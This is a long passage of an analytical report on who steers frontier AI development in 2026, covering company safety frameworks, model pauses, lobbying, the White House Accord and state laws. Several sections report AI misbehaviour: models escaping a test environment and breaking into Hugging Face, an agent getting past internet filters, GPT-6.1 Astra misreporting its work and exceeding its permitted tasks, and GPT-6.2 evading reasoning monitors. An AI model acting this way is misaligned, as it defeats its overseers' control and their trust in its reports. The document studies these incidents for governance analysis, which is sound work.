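4. The group recommends release, more testing or stricter conditions.
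5. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, decides.

The advisory group has little independence. Management appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and may decide without it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information, and the board can reverse a decision.

Outsiders learn the results from a system card, a report that comes out with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on training data, internal use, dangerous capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI published it on 17 November, the day it released the model, so outside experts could not use it to object before the release.

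Management also makes the final decision on changes to the framework, after the advisory group makes a recommendation. A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to that document, and its reasons for them, within 30 days.

Decisions about training and release depend heavily on judgement at each step. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and finds it very unclear how much assurance OpenAI would accept for its safeguards against misuse. Two careful panels could therefore reach different decisions from the same test results.

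### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used to work in much the same way. A model that crossed a capability threshold needed a higher standard of safeguards, called ASL-3 in the 2025 versions. If Anthropic could not put them in place immediately, it had to act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decided whether the safeguards were good enough.

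Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, relies more on published assessments. Anthropic now issues Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all its deployed models together, and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set goals for its safety work (Anthropic, 2026). An outsider can more easily check whether Anthropic met a roadmap goal than whether a model crossed a threshold.

Anthropic has had trouble applying its own thresholds. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

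The policy has gone through eight versions since September 2023, four of them between February and May 2026. Under the 2025 rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the public interest. Some changes followed compliance problems. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that this would avoid rushed work. In May 2026, it revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons two weeks before it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. There is no evidence that the release depended on the revision, but nothing outside the company prevents Anthropic from changing a threshold shortly before a model reaches it.

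Google DeepMind and Meta have published shorter documents of the same kind. Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" and links them to protection against theft of the weights and to safeguards at release. Under Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework, Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack. If the model only gave attackers significant help, Meta would not release it until it had reduced the risk. A model could avoid the first restriction once a rival's product offered the same help, because it would no longer uniquely enable the attack.

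All four documents cover whether a model is too dangerous, but none covers which skills a developer should train. Executives decide that mostly in private. OpenAI does publish a Model Spec describing how it wants its models to behave. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company reorganised it on 29 October 2026 around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to what people intend. OpenAI said its current models did not yet fully follow the new version.

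### Who can overrule management?

| Company | Who could overrule the chief executive | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee | They rely on management for most of their information |
| Anthropic | The board; the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of its members | A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust without its consent |
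| Google | The board of its parent, Alphabet, whose two founders hold about half the votes | No published role for the founders in releases |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, the controlling shareholder | He is also the chief executive |
| SpaceXAI | Elon Musk, who controls its parent, SpaceX | He also runs the company |

OpenAI's safety committee has the clearest formal power. When the company restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the committee could halt a release even if the company's own thresholds allowed it. Anthropic's trustees have no financial interest in the company, but their main power, choosing directors, takes time to affect a release. In April 2026, the company also gave them regular briefings, the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and the power to approve the reviewers.

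Neither OpenAI's committee nor Anthropic's Trust is publicly known to have stopped a release. They may still have had influence, because executives can drop a plan they expect the board to reject. Zuckerberg said in September 2026 that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He both runs and controls Meta, so that was a management decision.

OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 but took him back five days later, after nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave and Microsoft offered them jobs. The board had the legal power to remove him but could not have kept the company running without its staff.

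### Restricting who gets a model

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to invited partners because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The partners included large technology companies and organisations that maintain important software. Through Project Glasswing, they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction, so executives went outside the company's published procedure when they chose who could use the most capable hacking model of the time.

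OpenAI faced a similar decision with Astra, a model it was still developing. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. OpenAI slowed development while it strengthened security. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold.

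OpenAI released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra. Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, a Bulgarian news article, reports that a limited number of organisations got it first and that paying ChatGPT customers were due to get it within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking tasks, such as writing a working demonstration of an attack. OpenAI planned to give vetted security specialists a less restricted version through a programme called Daybreak. The company acknowledges in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the limits will also prevent some legitimate defensive work.

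OpenAI appears to have followed its Preparedness Framework only in part when it released Astra. It added safeguards during development, as the Critical level requires. But in the 2025 text, OpenAI also said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, and it apparently did not. It announced a rewrite on 18 August and released Astra 16 days later. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for its new practices. OpenAI thus developed and applied its safeguards for Critical models before it had finished a public standard for judging them.

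### Two pauses and a shelved model

The August pause followed an incident in July, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the website for open models. OpenAI first stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It then paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good results, of its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

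OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes software that now monitors the model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to more thorough automated checks. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimates that this monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models, though the amount varies widely.

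Those measures did not prevent another failure. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past the filters on its internet connection and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused nearly all training, testing and internal use that gave its most capable models access to tools. The Associated Press linked this second pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. The 20 September incident and the earlier ones may both have contributed to the pause.

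OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. The Preparedness Framework has no capability threshold for this kind of behaviour, so the decision depended largely on the company's judgement.

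On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. It had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The next day, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out a three-stage procedure: research, employee use and public release. A model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage.

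It is hard to tell from outside why GPT-6.2 passed and GPT-6.1 did not. According to system card passages quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 performed about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Leaving out obstacles resembles a problem for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may have been much better than GPT-6.1 and only slightly worse than GPT-6, but outsiders cannot check this without a published pass mark or results for GPT-6.1.

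### How far does competition bind developers?

Each of these restraints was fairly short.

| Restraint | How long it lasted |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic keeps its best hacking model from the public | About two months, until it released the newer Fable 5 with filters |
| OpenAI delays GPT-6 Astra | Four weeks from the first warning to release |
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks for models intended for release, longer for the largest run |
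| OpenAI's September pause | Less than eight weeks |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Seven weeks until it released GPT-6.2 |

No regulator or rival ended any of them. Each company went ahead when it considered its safeguards sufficient, but each also had strong commercial reasons to hurry. Bloomberg notes that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 days before Anthropic's planned stock market debut, while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI advertised the model as better than Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost.

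Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 is clearer evidence of competitive pressure. In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. It dropped this promise in version 3.0, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. Anthropic reasoned that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued. It called the policy a "voluntary framework" when announcing the new version, and clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

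The change may have made less practical difference than it seems. Critics had argued since 2023 that the original policy did not strictly require a pause and that Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway. But employees, journalists and customers can no longer cite that public promise to hold the company to account.

OpenAI's framework also covers this situation. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if it confirms this rigorously, judges that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change, and stays more protective than the rival. OpenAI itself judges whether it meets these conditions. Google's 2025 framework was looser still. Under it, Google's adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. If several developers rely on clauses like these,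 one careless release could lower standards at all of them, although OpenAI's last condition limits how far it could lower its own.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also limit what developers can achieve by restricting their own models. They trail the best closed models by about four months. If the same lag applied to hacking, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6 Astra would appear around January 2027, and its users could train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The lag in hacking could easily be longer, because the four-month figure describes general capability and developers may withhold the weights of a model that is good at attacks. Even so, restricting a closed model mostly gives defenders time to prepare. Project Glasswing used that time to let organisations repair their software first.

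The view that nobody steers frontier AI fits the timing of releases well, since none of the restraints in the table delayed a comparable capability by more than a few months. The view fits safeguards less well. OpenAI accepted expensive monitoring and cut its training systems off from the internet, and it kept both measures after the pauses ended, although a competitor could save money by doing neither. Whether OpenAI keeps them if a rival takes the lead will test this view better than anything that happened in 2026.

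### Why internal use matters

A frontier model can affect the world while only the developer's employees have access to it. The Hugging Face incident is the clearest example. Standart reports that an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release played the main role. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Even the strictest release rule would not have prevented the attack.

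OpenAI seems to have protected its public products better than its own research systems. In a blog post quoted by Axios, the company said that, based on later tests, it believed the safeguards on those products at the time would have prevented the incident. Before July, it mainly monitored internal assistants and the largest training runs, and did not monitor every run with access to tools. It now monitors frontier models in most settings and in all internal deployments that use tools. But its Frontier Governance Framework, the document tied to its legal duties, covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight.

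Internal use can also speed up research on the next model. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High level of self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way to reach the Critical level is to let the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, four weeks) and sustain that pace for several months. If a law took two years to pass and the four-week pace held throughout, the company would make about 26 generations' worth of progress in the meantime.

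GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public at the High level of self-improvement. Employees used it before the release, so it may have helped with research before then. At this level, the framework specifically requires strong security, mainly to protect the model from theft and misuse. This requirement does not limit how much research the model may do.

In a blog post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today and that whether to proceed must depend on "informed democratic choices". Under its own procedure, which does not provide for such choices, the advisory group reviews the evidence, management decides, and the board can object.

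### What can employees change?

Employees are often the first to know that a model has failed a test. At OpenAI, they can ask for a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, and they can report suspected violations of the framework. Anthropic expanded its reporting channels in February 2026 and added a way to ask informally whether something might break its policy. Reports made through these channels go to the same management that decides on releases, though they can also reach boards.

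Staff can also go public. Supporters of slower development used the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" to pressure the companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September 2026 and warned that AI could kill all humans. He left before his shares in the company vested, NDTV reported, so the warning is hard to dismiss as self-interested. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for a slower pace, but there is no evidence that the resignation prompted him. Neither the letter nor the resignation is known to have delayed a particular model.

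OpenAI's employees had far more influence in 2023, when nearly all of them threatened to leave at once. They used that influence to bring back a chief executive. Employees with valuable shares may be reluctant to make the same threat to stop a profitable product. The threat also works only while a developer needs its researchers. If models take over more of the researchers' work, management will lose less when researchers resign.

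## How do executives and company money influence governments?

A developer can rewrite its own safety framework, but governments can take its products off the market and deny its suppliers export licences. Executives therefore try to influence governments by meeting officials in person, bringing problems and proposals to public attention, drafting texts that governments adopt, and paying for lobbyists and election advertising.

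Contact between executives and officials is easy to document, but its effect is much harder to establish. A meeting a few days before a favourable decision shows only that an executive had a chance to persuade an official. Better evidence would be an official's admission, wording from a company draft that reappears in the final text, or a policy change that no other motive explains well.

### Jensen Huang's campaign for chip sales to China

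Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, once considered government affairs trivial, according to two former employees quoted in The New York Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wins US chip sales reversal, boosts AI dominance*. That changed in April 2025, when the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 chip to China. Huang travelled with President Trump, testified before Congress and courted allies in the White House. In July he told Trump in the Oval Office that the United States was giving up the Chinese market to local rivals. Within days, Nvidia announced that the government would let it sell the H20 again.

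The timing suggests that Huang persuaded Trump, and *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump* (Mukherjee, 2025) reports that insiders credited him. Officials, however, said they had traded access to the H20 for Chinese concessions, and Mint's *Nvidia's Huang Wins China Reprieve in Rare Trade War Reversal* calls it unclear how much Huang's lobbying contributed. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, was also making much the same argument as Huang from inside the government. These explanations are compatible, because an official looking for something to offer China will more readily offer chips if Nvidia's chief executive has just assured him that selling them is good for America.

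The evidence that Huang influenced policy is somewhat stronger for the more powerful H200. On 3 December 2025, he met Trump and then spoke privately to Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee. Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia’s CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025) quotes him telling reporters that "we can't degrade the chips that we sell to China", because Chinese buyers would not accept them. Five days later, Trump agreed to H200 sales. The government had gone from allowing a chip weakened for China to allowing a standard one, as Huang had asked. It also had a financial motive, since it was to receive a share of the proceeds. Nobody has published a record of what convinced Trump.

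Huang's access helped him less in Congress. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, remained sceptical after the closed meeting. The organisers had left out Democrats, who demanded that Huang testify in public. He did so a year later, in much worse circumstances.

### How Trump influenced Nvidia's board

On 29 October 2026, the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials considered Alice Huang, a former executive at the data centre company Megaspeed, a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's Jensen Huang (no relation). According to NPR's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang steps down amid alleged spy scandal* (2026), the newspaper said officials believed China had recruited her to spy on him and possibly to influence policy. NPR had not independently confirmed this, and China's foreign ministry called the allegations baseless. Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair on 8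 November, and Nvidia's board opened an investigation.

He resigned on 12 November, while the board was reportedly preparing to remove him. On 17 November, the board said it did not intend to bring him back. It reinstated him on 23 November, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors, according to Lau and colleagues. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said afterwards, according to The Straits Times' *Trump tapped Vance as emissary to Nvidia board to ease concerns*.

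The directors also had a commercial motive to reinstate Huang. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after the resignation, and its shares rose 31 per cent on the day Huang returned. But the directors probably knew about much of the loss when they ruled out his return on 17 November, so government pressure more likely explains their sudden reversal. Khaama Press' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* reports that the board acknowledged "input" from senior officials. The board said it was confident that Huang's return posed no national security risk.

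This is better evidence of an effect than anything in Huang's own lobbying, but here the government influenced the company. No statute gives the president a say in who runs Nvidia, so this was not executive discretion in the usual sense. The directors knew that Trump's officials decide on Nvidia's export licences, although there is no public evidence that anyone mentioned licences to them. Trump also owns Nvidia shares and stood to gain if the price recovered.

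Investors added nearly $1 trillion to Nvidia's value when one man came back, so they seem to think it matters who the chief executive is. The view that nobody steers frontier AI implies that it should matter little. Part of the increase may reflect his access to Trump rather than his skill at running a chip company.

### What Huang told Congress

Two House committees questioned Huang in private on 1 December, and the Senate Banking Committee questioned him in public two days later. He said he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). He accepted that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. He also said he did not believe he had given Alice Huang sensitive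 information.

Huang also testified that Trump had called him twice after the resignation to ask about his family. Huang said he did not believe Trump expected anything in return for the reinstatement. The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators* reports that Huang said he had not known Trump owned Nvidia shares. Trump, however, had told CNBC that he and Huang discussed the reinstatement on 22 November. Both accounts could be true if the conversations covered more than one subject.

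Members of both parties were unconvinced. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "willful blindness". Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said Nvidia's general counsel had testified that Alice Huang once asked Jensen Huang for a government relations job at Nvidia in China. Nvidia declined to comment on this. After the hearing, the company maintained that it had complied with export law, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*.

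Under this pressure, Nvidia's board set up a committee to oversee national security and export control risks. The company also plans to appoint a chief compliance officer and will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. Huang's friendship with Trump helped him get his job back but did not spare him a hearing, because Congress doesn't need the president's permission to question a chief executive.

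### Amodei's call to slow down

Executives can also influence which problems governments discuss. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, developers coordinate the pace of progress, and governments cooperate globally.

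Anthropic made its commitment to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" but is not reported to have promised anything. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together.

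The firmest promises were about evaluators, which is unsurprising because a company can admit them on its own without giving up much. A company that slows down loses ground unless its competitors slow down too, and an agreement among competitors to develop products more slowly could break antitrust law. Amodei's second proposal therefore probably needs government help, or at least government permission.

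Trump was not persuaded, and by 14 September he had rejected new guardrails, writing that the only one AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Axios reported. Two weeks later, he signed an accord with AI companies that provides for outside evaluators, but none of its commitments mentions the pace of development. The essay may have helped to get evaluators into the accord. But independent checks were already an obvious demand, because developers already used outside testers and AI agents had broken into other companies' systems that summer.

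Leading companies may also benefit from the rules they ask for. A large developer that already pays for evaluators loses little if they become compulsory, while a small competitor may struggle to afford them. The proposal may still be a good one, but this advantage is a reason for someone other than the leading developers to decide the details, such as who has to comply and what evaluators are allowed to see.

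### Who wrote the White House Accord?

Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. According to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), which summarises Semafor's original report, Zuckerberg discussed AI regulation with House Speaker Mike Johnson when they sat together at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg then spoke to Huang about principles that the big companies could accept and sent a draft to other executives. Huang helped to bring in more companies. In Semafor's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, Gold (2026) attributes the link to the dinner to an unnamed source. If the account is right, the accord went from that conversation to the president's signature in about a week.

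The signatories lead or represent Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest suppliers of computing power, made no commitment under the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign.

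| Question | What the Accord provides |
| --- | --- |
| Who monitors the models? | The company, during training and deployment |
| Who checks that the monitoring works? | An internal team, then an independent outside auditor or evaluator |
| Who receives the reports? | An independent committee of the company's own board |
| Who sets the standards? | The companies, at regular meetings |
| What is the penalty for a breach? | None |

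The outside audit is the most demanding part of the Accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the Accord sets no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Each company can presumably choose an auditor, pay it and agree on what it will test. The six companies could make the audits much stricter at their regular meetings or leave them as they are.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*. But the signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

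By Bovens's definition, the Accord creates only a weak form of accountability. A board committee can question management about an auditor's findings, but no regulator, legislature or court receives the report. At Meta and SpaceX, the committee would also have little power over Zuckerberg and Musk, who could vote its members out at the next board election.

### Other texts that companies influenced

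Trump's June executive order on early access to frontier models also changed after objections from the industry. A consultant quoted in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* says Trump postponed the signing in May after industry pushback, including from Sacks, who had left the White House by then. O'Brien's (2026) Associated Press report, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, attributes the postponement to Trump's own concerns, which the industry may have shared. The final order shortened the government's early access, but neither account proves that companies caused this change.

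A few companies then saw the detailed framework for carrying out the order before their critics did. On 9 September, advocates for AI regulation wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework and develop it openly (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). Without the text, they could not object to particular provisions as those companies could.

VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* that by October, the Accord's signatories were working on different versions of a system for regulating themselves and possibly each other. Their plans went beyond safety. Anthropic pledged 5 per cent of its shares to a public benefit fund, Musk promised every American child a share in SpaceX, and Altman suggested giving the US government 5 per cent of OpenAI.

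Altman's idea for the government to own part of OpenAI would create a conflict of interest, because the government would lose money whenever its regulators delayed one of the company's products. It already faced a similar conflict over chips, because it would have earned money from every H200 it allowed Nvidia to sell to China. The OpenAI plan is still preliminary, and Congress would probably have to approve it.

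The companies had drafted the Accord to suit themselves, but they could not stop the White House from demanding more than self-regulation a few weeks later. Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and interacted improperly with government websites. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force responded that companies must report security incidents and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". It is unclear which law would allow the Force to punish a company that refused.

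### From company policy to law

Company safety frameworks have had a more lasting influence on the law than the Accord has so far. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish similar documents. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53 turned the idea into rules in 2025.

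Lawmakers adopted three practices that AI companies already used: risk thresholds, safeguards tied to those thresholds, and a report at each model's release. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities and what they do about them. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, similar to the system cards that OpenAI and Anthropic were already issuing. The EU code asks its signatories for a "Safety and Security Framework" that sorts risks into tiers and links them to safeguards.

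They also left companies to decide when to hold back a model. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its own thresholds and penalises it for failing to follow its own framework, but the law does not set a level of hacking ability at which a model must be held back. A company with a vague framework is therefore less likely to break the law than one that makes precise promises. A company can also change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons.

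Still, the companies did not get everything they might have wanted. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers and requires developers to tell the state about serious incidents, and the EU code gives a public authority access to information that companies had kept private. Developers also disagreed about the rules. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while Meta refused to sign the EU code. Legislators may have copied company frameworks mainly because nobody else had a tested method for managing these risks.

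### Money in the 2026 elections

AI developers spend modest sums on registered lobbying. In 2024, Meta reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying, and OpenAI reported less than $2 million. Two networks of political funds spent far more on the 2026 midterm elections. Both used super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate their spending with candidates.

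| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best-known donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic |
| Aim | Light federal rules instead of state laws | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The sums spent and the results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which was published before all the races had been decided. Leading the Future's candidates won 85 per cent of their races, but many were in safe seats and would have won without its help. Public First backed candidates in fewer races and won 59 per cent of them.

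Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that part of Public First's network had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic's $40 million equals about 12 hours of sales at its end-of-March revenue rate, so a developer could easily spend much more. OpenAI did not fund Leading the Future as a company. Its global policy chief reportedly helped conceive the group, according to Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), although OpenAI stresses that the group is independent.

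Meta adds to the two networks' spending through its own fund, the American Technology Excellence Project. The fund aims in part to counter state AI regulation, according to CNN's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025).

The most expensive contest between the networks was a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost and blamed AI "oligarchs", although Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future. Leading the Future's attacks may still have hurt him, since nobody knows how he would have done if neither group had taken part.

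His defeat then cost Leading the Future donations from two of its backers. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected, and the investor Ron Conway said he would not give again. OpenAI's staff had more visible influence on their president's political donations than employees have had on the release of most models.

Campaign spending does not guarantee donors the policy they want, even when their candidate wins. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, Florida's new governor, who later supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. It also spent more than $4.1 million supporting a Republican senator in South Carolina who lost. The new members of the House include the architects of major state AI laws in California and Colorado, both of whom had help from Public First.

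Musk's record was worse. He gave $486 million to candidates and committees, but only two of the 40 candidates he backed with at least $100,000 won, according to The Straits Times' *Musk gave record $629 million to super PACs in US midterm elections* (2026). AI was only one of many issues in those races, and Republicans did badly nearly everywhere, so the result is weak evidence of what money can do in a closer year.

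The advertisements seldom discussed AI. One praised a Utah congresswoman with a quotation from Trump, and another praised an Oregon congresswoman for fighting for local jobs. Voters who saw them could hardly tell that they were choosing between two approaches to AI regulation. Culpepper's argument about quiet politics helps explain the tactic, because voters are less likely to oppose what a company wants if they don't notice it.

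Money may also matter more after an election than during it. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman reminded his opponents after the midterms. A group that wants to block a bill therefore needs only 41 senators. But Leading the Future also wants a federal law to replace state rules, and that would need 60 votes too.

Politicians also pressure donors. In October 2025, someone familiar with Trump's thinking told NBC News that Leading the Future's decision to hire a Democratic strategist was "a slap in the face". Leading the Future's first two ads, that December, supported a "Trump conservative" in Texas and attacked Bores. Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* concludes that the warning seemed to be working. The order of events fits that conclusion, but the group already had its own reasons to oppose Bores,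 and it later supported Democrats too.

### Is some of this influence justified?

Governments need technical knowledge held mostly by AI companies. An official who has never tested a frontier model would struggle to write a sensible threshold for dangerous hacking ability, and a badly written rule can block useful work without preventing attacks. On this view, lawmakers who borrowed from company frameworks were being practical.

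This is a good reason to consult companies, but a weaker reason to let them write the first draft. Public evaluators such as the Commerce Department's CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, and non-profits such as METR, also know how to test models. A developer knows more than they do about its own systems, but it also knows which rules would cost it the most. Officials who hear only from companies will struggle to tell technical advice from self-interest. Public comments help because competitors and critics can point out the difference.

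Companies also lose quite often. Several large technology companies wanted a moratorium on state AI laws, and they had money, expertise and a sympathetic president. The Senate still voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the proposed moratorium. The industry was not united, however, as Anthropic had opposed it.

Two weeks after that vote, Nvidia announced that it could sell the H20 in China again. Procedure probably helps explain why the industry got its way on the H20 but not on the moratorium. The moratorium's supporters needed a majority of senators to vote for it on the record, whereas Huang could appeal directly to a president who could change the policy without a vote. Quiet politics doesn't explain the different outcomes, because both decisions attracted plenty of public attention.

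## What can legislatures, regulators, courts and voters decide?

Legislatures, regulators and courts need legal power to act on a frontier developer, and most of the relevant laws are new. California's law has applied since January 2026. The European Commission could not enforce its rules for AI models until August 2026. The US Congress can summon chief executives, but it has not passed a general law on frontier AI. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

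| Venue | Demand information? | Require an audit? | Fine? | Stop a release? | Used so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Congress | Yes, by subpoena | Only by passing a law | Only by passing a law | Only by passing a law | Hearings and inquiries |
| California (SB 53) | Yes | No | Up to $1 million per violation | No | Developers file and publish documents; no known fine |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Yes | No | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | No | Applies from January 2027 |
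| Illinois (SB 315) | Yes, much like California | Unclear | Probably | No known power | No known case |
| European Commission's AI Office | Yes | It can test a model itself or appoint experts | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, it can restrict or withdraw a model | Requests for information; no known fine or withdrawal |
| United Kingdom | Only under general laws, such as data protection | Only under general laws | Only under general laws | No power specific to AI models | Tests that developers agree to |
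| China | Yes | Yes, before a public launch | Yes | Yes, by refusing registration | Routinely |

Only the European Union and China have a standing power to keep a model off their markets because of the risks it poses, and only China checks models before release. The US government forced Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market under export law, which Congress did not write for that purpose.

### What the state laws require

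California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heavier duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A developer whose largest model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations would not be covered unless post-training added more than 4 × 10²⁵.

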